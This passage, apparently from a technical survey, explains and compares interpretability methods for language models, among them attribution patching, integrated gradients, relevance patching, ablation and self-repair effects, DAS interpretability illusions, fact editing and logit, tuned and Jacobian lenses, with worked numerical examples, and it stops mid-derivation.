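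Kramár and colleagues examined the three worst misses among MLP units that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B. The direct effects of two were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

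Even with both repairs, AtP\* can miss a component's effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the components that it ranked low. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't, and use a statistical test to put an upper limit on any effect that AtP\* could have missed.

Kramár and colleagues found that in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching identified the most important components with fewer forward passes than the alternatives they tried, such as patching components in blocks. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text. The experiments tested only whether the method found the right components, not how close its estimates of the effect sizes were to the true values.

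### Normalisation and large changes

Normalisation layers divide the residual stream by a measure of its own size. Kramár and colleagues study the simplest version, $h/\|h\|$. Making $h$ longer doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero along $h$, and attribution patching ignores any change in that direction. Nanda had suggested treating the denominator as a constant instead. Starting from $h=(1,0)$, the two approaches predict:

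| New activation | True output | Using the gradient | With a fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.2,\,0)$ | $(1,\,0)$ | $(1,\,0)$ | $(1.2,\,0)$ |
| $(0,\,1)$ | $(0,\,1)$ | $(1,\,1)$ | $(0,\,1)$ |
| $(-1,\,0)$ | $(-1,\,0)$ | $(1,\,0)$ | $(-1,\,0)$ |

A fixed denominator gives the exact answer whenever the new activation has the same length as the old one. It is also usually better when the patch turns the activation by more than 60°, but often worse for small changes.

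Patching one unit or head barely changes the direction of the residual stream, so the ordinary gradient is usually the better choice. Patching the whole residual stream at a position can change its direction substantially. Large changes also tend to increase the Taylor error and can move the activation from one plateau to another. Kramár and colleagues advise using exact patching for whole layers, which are usually few enough to test one by one.

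### Integrated gradients for circuits

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can perform a task without the rest of the network. An edge is a connection from one component $u$ to a later component $v$. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching each one separately is slow. Edge attribution patching instead multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient with respect to $v$'s input.

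Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combine this with integrated gradients. If $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, meaning the vectors that enter the first layer, the score of an edge is

$$(z_u'-z_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\nabla_v L\Big(e'+\frac km(e-e')\Big),$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts. They use $m=5$, so the method takes about five times as long as the original. With $m=1$ the two methods are the same.

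The averaging also makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and patched predictions as $L$, for which attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero. This divergence is zero before any patch and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero. The gradient is generally not zero at the blended inputs.

However, this formula follows a different path from patching. Patching one edge leaves the other activations at their original values, whereas blending the embeddings changes them all together. Suppose the output is $ab$, and both $a$ and $b$ go from 1 to 0. Patching $a$ alone changes the output by −1, as the gradient predicts. Along the blended path, the gradient with respect to $a$ averages ½, so integrated gradients gives −½. But the integrated gradients scores for $a$ and $b$ add up to −1, the effect of patching both, while the two separate patching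 effects add up to −2.

This may help to explain the rather mixed results that Hanna and colleagues report for GPT-2 small. They compared both methods with exact patching on six tasks:

- Scores from integrated gradients had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task. The correlation for edge attribution patching was always lower.
- The typical errors of the two methods were almost the same size.
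- Edge attribution patching ranked the full set of edges better. Integrated gradients agreed better with exact patching about the top 50 or so.

Integrated gradients nonetheless found better circuits. To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues replaced the activations on every edge outside it with those from the reference prompt. If the model scores $b$ on the original prompt and $b'$ on the reference prompt, a circuit that scores $s$ has a faithfulness of $(s-b')/(b-b')$. In one task, indirect object identification, the model might have to complete a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then gives some milk to someone, where the right next word is "Mary". The score is how much more strongly the model predicts the right name than the other one. GPT-2 small scores 3.80 on average on the original prompts and 0.03 on the reference prompts, so a circuit that scores 2.29 has a faithfulness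 of 0.6.

Both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 on this task, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. On subject–verb agreement, edge attribution patching produced no useful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. It missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the other methods scored highly.

Averaging the gradients from the two original prompts worked as well as five-step integrated gradients on all but one task. This average would fail on the sigmoid from 6 to −6, so its success may mean that networks are seldom saturated at both ends of the path. If the sigmoid's input instead goes from 6 to 0, only one end is saturated, and the average is closer than the gradient at 6 alone. The average predicts a change of −0.76 and the gradient at 6 predicts −0.015, while the true change is −0.50.

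### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take a different approach that needs no extra passes. They keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique divides an output score among the units of the previous layer, then among those of the layer before it, and so on. Its rules try to keep the total score the same from layer to layer. In a transformer, most of them amount to treating part of the computation as a constant during the backward pass:

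| Operation | What the rule holds fixed |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, $(x-\bar x)/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}$ | The denominator |
| GELU activation function, $x\,\Phi(x)$, or SiLU, $x\,\sigma(x)$ | The factor $\Phi(x)$ or $\sigma(x)$ |
| Linear layer | Nothing, so the rule gives the ordinary gradient |
| Product of a signal and a gate, $x\,g(x)$ | Half of the product |
| Attention, $\sum_i A_{ij}x_i$ | The attention weights $A_{ij}$ |

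Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Alternative rules for linear layers reduce noise or favour positive contributions.

The rule for activation functions replaces the slope at $x$ with the average slope between 0 and $x$, because GELU is zero at zero. For a single unit, it therefore equals integrated gradients with a starting point of zero. At $x=-2$, the true slope of GELU is −0.085, but the rule uses 0.023. If we patch the unit from −2 to 2, its output rises by exactly 2. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.34, while the rule predicts a rise of 0.09, which has the right sign but is much too small.

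The rule for gates corrects double counting. If the two factors are 2 and 3 and both fall to zero, their product falls by 6, but the gradient predicts a fall of 12. Halving that prediction gives the correct value of 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the attention rule. Holding the attention weights fixed would give every query and key a score of zero, which would worsen the saturation problem when patching them. They used the gate rule only in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, because the GPT-2 and Pythia models have no such gates.

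### Agreement by model and component

They then compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation for attribution patching, then for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
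| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

Attribution patching works well for attention outputs in six of the eight models. It does much worse on the residual stream, as we would expect from the size of the patches and the normalisation layers. It does worst on MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and Nanda had already found linear approximations unreliable there.

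Relevance patching is better, often by a wide margin, in every case except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. But in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, its correlations are only 0.55 to 0.62, so it explains about 30% to 40% of the variance in the true effects. We can't tell from one model whether size is the cause. The comparison also covers only one task, and a Pearson correlation would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too large.

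The same researchers tested relevance patching on features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Marks and colleagues had used such features to study subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They estimated the features' effects with a version of integrated gradients that interpolates activations one layer at a time, so it needs more compute for deeper models. On this task, relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 individual units were needed to account for half.

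### Results on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, tests circuit-finding methods on the same tasks and models. It measures the faithfulness of circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and scores each method by the average distance between its circuits' faithfulness and 1, so a perfect score is 0. The table shows some of the results, including those for multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

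| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder ARC, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
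| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

("Names" is indirect object identification. Exact patching was too slow for the larger models.)

Integrated gradients with blended inputs was the best method on average, but plain attribution patching did slightly better on both Llama tasks in the table.

Exact patching was best in GPT-2 Small but much worse than its approximations in Qwen. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching, which is slow. They also point out that exact patching tests each edge separately, while testing a circuit involves removing thousands of edges at once. As with the ten copies of a signal discussed earlier, edges can matter little individually but a great deal together. So a method can find good circuits without accurately predicting the effects of single patches, and the benchmark scores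 do not measure agreement between gradients and patching.

Teams later competed on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that it helped to combine several methods and discard components whose effects were unstable.

### An exact linear description of one input

If we hold enough of a transformer's nonlinear factors fixed, the whole network becomes linear. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, fixes the denominators in the normalisation layers, the nonlinear factors in the activation functions and the attention weights, all at the values they take on one prompt. The Jacobian of the resulting network, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, has one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token. If the model's linear layers have no constant terms, these matrices reproduce the final output vector from the token embeddings $e_i$:

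$$y=\sum_iJ_i^+e_i.$$

The relative error was below $10^{-13}$ for Qwen 3 14B in double-precision arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian gave an output far from the correct one. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), found errors of about $10^{-6}$ in single precision.

This accuracy is remarkable, but we can learn very little from it about what happens when the input changes. For any function, and any nonzero input $e$ with output $y$, the matrix $ye^\top/\|e\|^2$ also gives exactly $y$ when multiplied by $e$. We can write down this matrix from $e$ and $y$ alone, without knowing how the function works. The detached Jacobian does contain information about the network's weights, but we can't conclude from the reconstruction error that the Jacobian predicts anything about other inputs.

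The function $f(h)=h^2$ shows the difference between reconstructing an output and predicting a change. We can write it as $h\cdot h$ and fix the first factor at 3, which gives the linear function $3h$. This is exactly right at $h=3$, but its slope is 3 and the true slope is 6. Starting from 3, the two slopes predict these changes in the output:

| New value of $h$ | True change | Using the gradient | With the factor fixed |
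|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 0 | −9 | −18 | −9 |
| −3 | 0 | −36 | −18 |

The gradient is more accurate for small changes. The fixed factor is exact when $h$ is set to zero, because of the reconstruction property, and it also has the smaller error for the change to −3. This probably helps explain why relevance patching, which fixes many of the same factors, can predict the effects of large patches better than gradients do. But relevance patching is not guaranteed to be accurate for a patch from another prompt.

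Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed and can be very different a short distance away. Golden considers this less of a problem for language models, because their inputs are separate tokens and embeddings between tokens correspond to no real text. But replacing one word with another is a large change that can alter which earlier words the attention heads attend to. The detached Jacobian holds the attention weights fixed, so it cannot predict that part of the effect.

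Some evidence suggests that the matrices capture meaningful content. Golden computed them at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of unrelated prompts and mixed the results into each model's activations. In the examples, three models mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, one in the middle of a sentence about visiting Arizona. These results suggest that the matrices can steer a model towards a concept, but the experiment doesn't test whether they predict how changing the original prompt would change the output.

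## When is it the intervention that misleads?

Researchers usually judge gradients and correlations by how well they match an intervention, as in the comparisons with exact patching. Patching shows exactly what the network outputs when an activation takes a new value. The mistakes come when researchers use that output to explain what the network does without an intervention.

### The replacement value

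Removing a component means replacing its activation with another value, and that value can itself harm performance. Suppose a unit's value is 1 or 3 equally often, the correct output is that value, and the loss is the squared error. The intact network has a loss of 0.

| Replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | 5 |
| The unit's value on a random input | 2 |
| The mean, 2 | 1 |

No constant gives a lower loss than the mean here, so 1 is the lowest loss possible without information about the unit's value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* attributes any loss beyond that of the best constant to "spoofing", in which the replacement gives later layers wrong information instead of merely withholding the right information. In this example, spoofing accounts for four-fifths of the loss from zero-ablation and half of the loss from random values. The best constant has no formula in a real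 network, so the researchers find it by gradient descent. It need not be a value that the component ever takes, and the unit in this example never takes its mean value of 2.

The choice of replacement value also changes the size of the circuits found. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a circuit needed more components to perform well when everything outside it was set to zero than when it was set to its mean. The suggested reason is that all components write to the same residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive.

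Researchers can also corrupt the prompt instead of a component. They run the model on a clean prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", run it on a corrupted version, then repeat the corrupted run with one clean activation restored. A component counts as important if restoring its activation brings back the answer "Paris". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting the prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum".

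They tried both noise and swapped words on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign of where the model recalls facts. With swapped words, the peak was hardly visible. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words.

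The two methods also gave different results for attention heads in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. When Zhang and Nanda measured effects by the probability of the correct name, swapping detected one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output, and noise detected none. Noise detected one of the two heads that respond to the repeated name, and swapping detected neither.

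Noise seems to disrupt some of the mechanisms it is meant to test. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name, as they should, but after noise they split their attention 0.26 to 0.21 between the two names. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers brought back the full preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. One head that helps on clean prompts appeared harmful under noise.

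Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping wherever possible, but they don't conclude that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did, so noise does not always exaggerate.

Swapping can also mislead, because it can only detect components whose activations differ between the two prompts, and so would miss a head that does the same essential work on both. Replacing the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda instead changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every variant of the method found all three.

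### Compensation by later layers

Even a well-chosen replacement can make a component look less important than it is, because later layers may compensate for the change. *The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath and colleagues, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared two effects on the score of the model's top answer: the layer's direct effect, and the total effect, including the reactions of later layers, of replacing the layer's output with its output from other prompts.

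For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less after an ablation.

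In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer contributes 10 directly and later layers restore 7, ablation shows an effect of only 3. The direct effect predicted compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Compensation was much less predictable in early layers and at the end of the network.

This model was trained without dropout, which would have been a natural explanation for the backups because it rewards redundant copies of a signal. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, so networks with backups do better.

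Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), ablated single attention heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training text. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not appear as a drop in the final score. If the direct effect falls by 1 and the score falls by 0.4, self-repair is 0.6. They averaged it over the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, to measure repair of the head's real work rather than noise. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so ablating them still changed the score by a small but noticeable amount.

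Incomplete repair means that ablation still detects important components, though it can rank them badly. Measuring direct effects as well helps, but it doesn't settle everything, because a small total effect can arise in two ways. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with an output $y=x+f$, where $x$ is one component's contribution and $f$ is a later layer's response:

- With a backup, $f$ is zero while $x$ is intact, and supplies the missing amount when someone removes $x$.
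- With erasure, $f=-x$ at all times, so the later layer always cancels the component.

Ablating $x$ changes nothing whether $x$ has a backup or its effect is erased, even though $x$ produces the output of the intact network in the first case and contributes nothing to the final result in the second. Ablation correctly shows whether the output would change without the component, but not which component is producing the output now.

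### A direction made from two unrelated parts

Researchers often want to patch a single direction and leave the rest of the layer alone. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patch changes the activations by $(v^\top\delta)\,v$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the activations on the two inputs. In a linear network, the output therefore changes by

$$(v^\top\delta)\,(v^\top\nabla f).$$

The effect of patching along $v$ depends on how much the data vary along $v$ and how sensitive the output is to changes along $v$. The patch has an effect if both are nonzero, even if the variation comes from one component of $v$ and the sensitivity from another. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

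Their original toy network, which differs slightly from the three-unit network used so far, has

$$h=(x,\;0,\;x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3=x.$$

Unit 1 varies with the input but is causally disconnected, unit 2 is dormant, and unit 3 carries the signal. Now take the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, and patch from $x'=5$ into $x=1$:

1. The activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$, so $\delta=(4,0,4)$.
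2. The difference along $v$ is $v^\top\delta=4/\sqrt2\approx2.83$, and all of it comes from unit 1.
3. The patch adds $2.83\,v=(2,2,0)$, which gives $(3,2,1)$.
4. The output is $2\times2+1=5$.

| What is patched | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(1,0,1)$ | 1 |
| Unit 1 | $(5,0,1)$ | 1 |
| Unit 2 | $(1,0,1)$ | 1 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | $(3,2,1)$ | 5 |
| Unit 3 | $(1,0,5)$ | 5 |

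Patching the combined direction has the same effect on the output as patching unit 3, although patching either of its parts alone has no effect. In the combined patch, the variation in unit 1 activates unit 2, which no real input activates.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. To find where the model stores the order of the two names in indirect object identification, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They searched the eighth MLP layer, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after it. The MLP has 3,072 units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect on its output. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference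 for the right name. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Ignored part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole layer | −8% | 123.6% |

(No part of the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so they counted a direction as ignored if the three name movers' queries did not depend on it.)

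In the MLP, patching along the learned direction loses most of its effect when the component that cannot affect the output is removed, and patching the whole layer does nothing useful. A search in an MLP with random weights found an even more effective direction. In the residual stream, the corresponding effects are similar, and the learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient of the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Derivative analysis and intervention therefore largely agree in the residual stream.

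### The reply to the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test rejects even unit 3, the obviously correct answer in the toy network. Only the activations' component along $(0,2,1)$ affects the output. Unit 3's direction, $(0,0,1)$, splits into a part along that direction, $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and a part that has no effect on the output, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$. If we drop the second part and patch with the first, the output is only 1.8 instead of 5.

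This calculation leaves the remaining part shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion even larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result:

| Direction | Full patch | Ignored part dropped | Dropped, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between units 1 and 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

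So neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions in this network. The supposedly illusory direction does better without rescaling, and both directions reduce to $(0,2,1)$ with it. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components of a circuit often carry the same signal, so a consistent shift of nearly 50% from one of them is large. In a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that this risks overfitting, and that such a direction may mean only "return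 this answer".

The deeper disagreement is over the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues think these directions reflect how the network really represents information. Makelov and colleagues accept that in the toy network the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation makes the combined direction look like the faithful one. They also accept that the MLP could contain two meaningful signals that cancel each other, but they consider this unlikely because the same argument would apply to every MLP layer between two communicating components, and because the effect also appears with random weights.

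The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also joined Makelov and colleagues as a co-author of the 2024 conference version. That version adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. We also can't tell good patches from bad ones by whether they leave the data support, since even patching unit 3 gives $(1,0,5)$, which no real input produces.

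### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, avoid having to settle what counts as an illusion by comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place. The whole-state patch requires no training. To first order, if we split the activations into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction separately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

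For a single pair of inputs, the largest first-order effect of any one direction is

$$\tfrac12\big(\delta^\top\nabla f+\|\delta\|\,\|\nabla f\|\big),$$

and the best direction lies halfway in angle between $\delta$ and $\nabla f$. In the toy network, patching everything changes the output by 4, but the best direction changes it by about 8.3. The remaining directions contribute about −4.3. If $\delta$ and $\nabla f$ are perpendicular, patching everything has no first-order effect, but some direction still has one. This is why a search can succeed in a layer that does nothing for the task.

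DAS usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the effect grows, so it favours directions with large effects. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the target was the effect of replacing the whole input. The learned effect came close to that target across fourteen models, so the excess comes mostly from the objective.

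Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because no earlier component can bypass it at that position. Even there, the intervention in their own success case moved the output by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from patching the whole residual stream.

### Locating a fact and editing it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J knows. They located each fact by adding noise to the subject's embeddings, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers and measuring how much of the right answer's probability returned. They edited each fact with ROME, which makes a small (rank-one) change to one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

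At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default, the correlation between the restored probability and editing success was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the patching result raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures are less striking than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation within a layer for anything to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more to explain, yet patching added at most 3.2 percentage points. Even the goal most like the patching experiment, making the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, showed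 only a weak relationship.

The noise could also be the cause, since it made the peak much sharper in Zhang and Nanda's experiments. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by setting representations to zero.

Their explanation is that patching shows which activations carry the fact on a normal run, whereas editing shows where a change can override it, which may be possible in many layers. Work by Makelov and colleagues suggests how. They found that in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction of an MLP's activations. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the intervention almost completely stopped working, with scores below 0.001. An edit can thus create a new pathway in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor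 evidence that the fact was stored in that layer, even though the edit changed the model as intended.

### Checking an intervention with more probes

Causal probing uses a probe to change what the activations encode, for example from a singular subject to a plural one, and then runs the rest of the model. The change may be incomplete or may alter other properties. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both problems with separate validation probes, trained on different data.

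Their test model was BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, and the task was to choose the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door". The subject's number should determine the verb, and the number of the nearer noun should not. They score an intervention on the subject's number as follows:

- **Completeness** is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's prediction and the intended one. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 when the target is 1, completeness is 0.8.
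- **Selectivity** is 1 minus the change in the prediction for the other property, as a share of the largest possible change. If the probability that the nearer noun is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is $1-0.3/0.9\approx0.67$.
- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two, here about 0.73. Doing nothing is perfectly selective, but it scores badly because it is incomplete.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) found a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity in every method they tested. Methods that tried to erase the subject's grammatical number were far less reliable than methods that replaced it with the opposite value. In the paper's 2024 version, linear interventions were more reliable in later layers and nonlinear ones in earlier layers. In the published version, nonlinear interventions were almost always more reliable.

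More complete and reliable interventions also changed BERT's behaviour more. This is encouraging, but a larger effect alone is not better evidence, as the results for DAS show. The scores also depend on probes, which can detect information that the model never uses. An intervention could therefore score well on the validation probe without changing what the later layers use. The nonlinear methods seem especially prone to this, because they alter the activations specifically to change a probe's prediction.

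### Alignment maps without limits

Some causal tests check whether a network implements a whole algorithm. The researcher chooses an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then changes one variable, translates back into activations and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. DAS uses linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

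A small example shows how a map can do the work. Suppose a layer merely copies two bits, $h=(a,b)$, and the rest of the network outputs 1 if $h_1+h_2>1.5$. The proposed algorithm has already computed $s=a\text{ AND }b$ at this layer. We can build a one-to-one lookup table that describes each activation by $s$ and a label $r$ for whatever else distinguishes the inputs:

| $r$ | Activation for $s=0$ | Activation for $s=1$ |
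|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0.1,0)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| 1 | $(0,0)$ | $(1.1,1)$ |
| 2 | $(0,1)$ | $(1,1.1)$ |
| 3 | $(1,0)$ | $(1.1,1.1)$ |

Four of these activations come from real inputs, and we can choose the other four. Changing $s$ while keeping $r$ always produces the right output, so the layer passes the test even though it hasn't computed AND.

Requiring the map to be linear rules out tables like this, but it assumes that networks represent their variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption there is no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that in Sutter and colleagues' results, even a linear map sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network got the task right, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

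## Do a fitted readout and an averaged Jacobian see the same content in a language model?

A regression slope and an average derivative are equal for Gaussian activations. Comparing two popular tools for studying language models shows how far this equality holds for real activations. At each layer, both tools replace all the later layers with a single linear map and turn the result into words. One tool fits its map to the model's recorded predictions, and the other averages Jacobians. They often produce different words from the same activation.

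### Three lenses

At the last step, a language model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to the activation $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

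This works fairly well in GPT-2 but poorly in several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M the top word was often just the input token. They give two reasons for such failures. Later layers add something to the residual stream even on average, and the activation covariance drifts from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with a constant $b_\ell$ and a matrix $A_\ell$:

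$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big).$$

Belrose and colleagues choose $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final next-token probabilities and the lens's. The method is correlational because it uses only recorded activations and outputs.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from the AI company Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute the average derivative

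$$J_\ell=\operatorname*{mean}_{t'\ge t}\;\frac{\partial z(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)},\qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the activation at position $t$, and $z(t')$ is the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one. The average is over pairs of positions in 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases that token's score, on average over contexts.

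### What Gaussian activations would predict

Suppose we fitted the tuned lens by least squares to the final activation at the same position. If $h_\ell$ were Gaussian and included everything the later layers use, then by Stein's lemma $A_\ell$ would equal the average Jacobian for $t'=t$. The two lenses would then differ only in the constant $b_\ell$, provided the J-lens also left out later positions.

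The tuned lens has a different training objective, however. Let $p(h)$ be the model's next-token probabilities and $q(h)$ the lens's. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the lens's logits is $q-p$. If we ignore normalisation, the best fit therefore satisfies

$$W_U^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,h)=W_U^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,h),$$

and for Gaussian activations Stein's lemma turns this into

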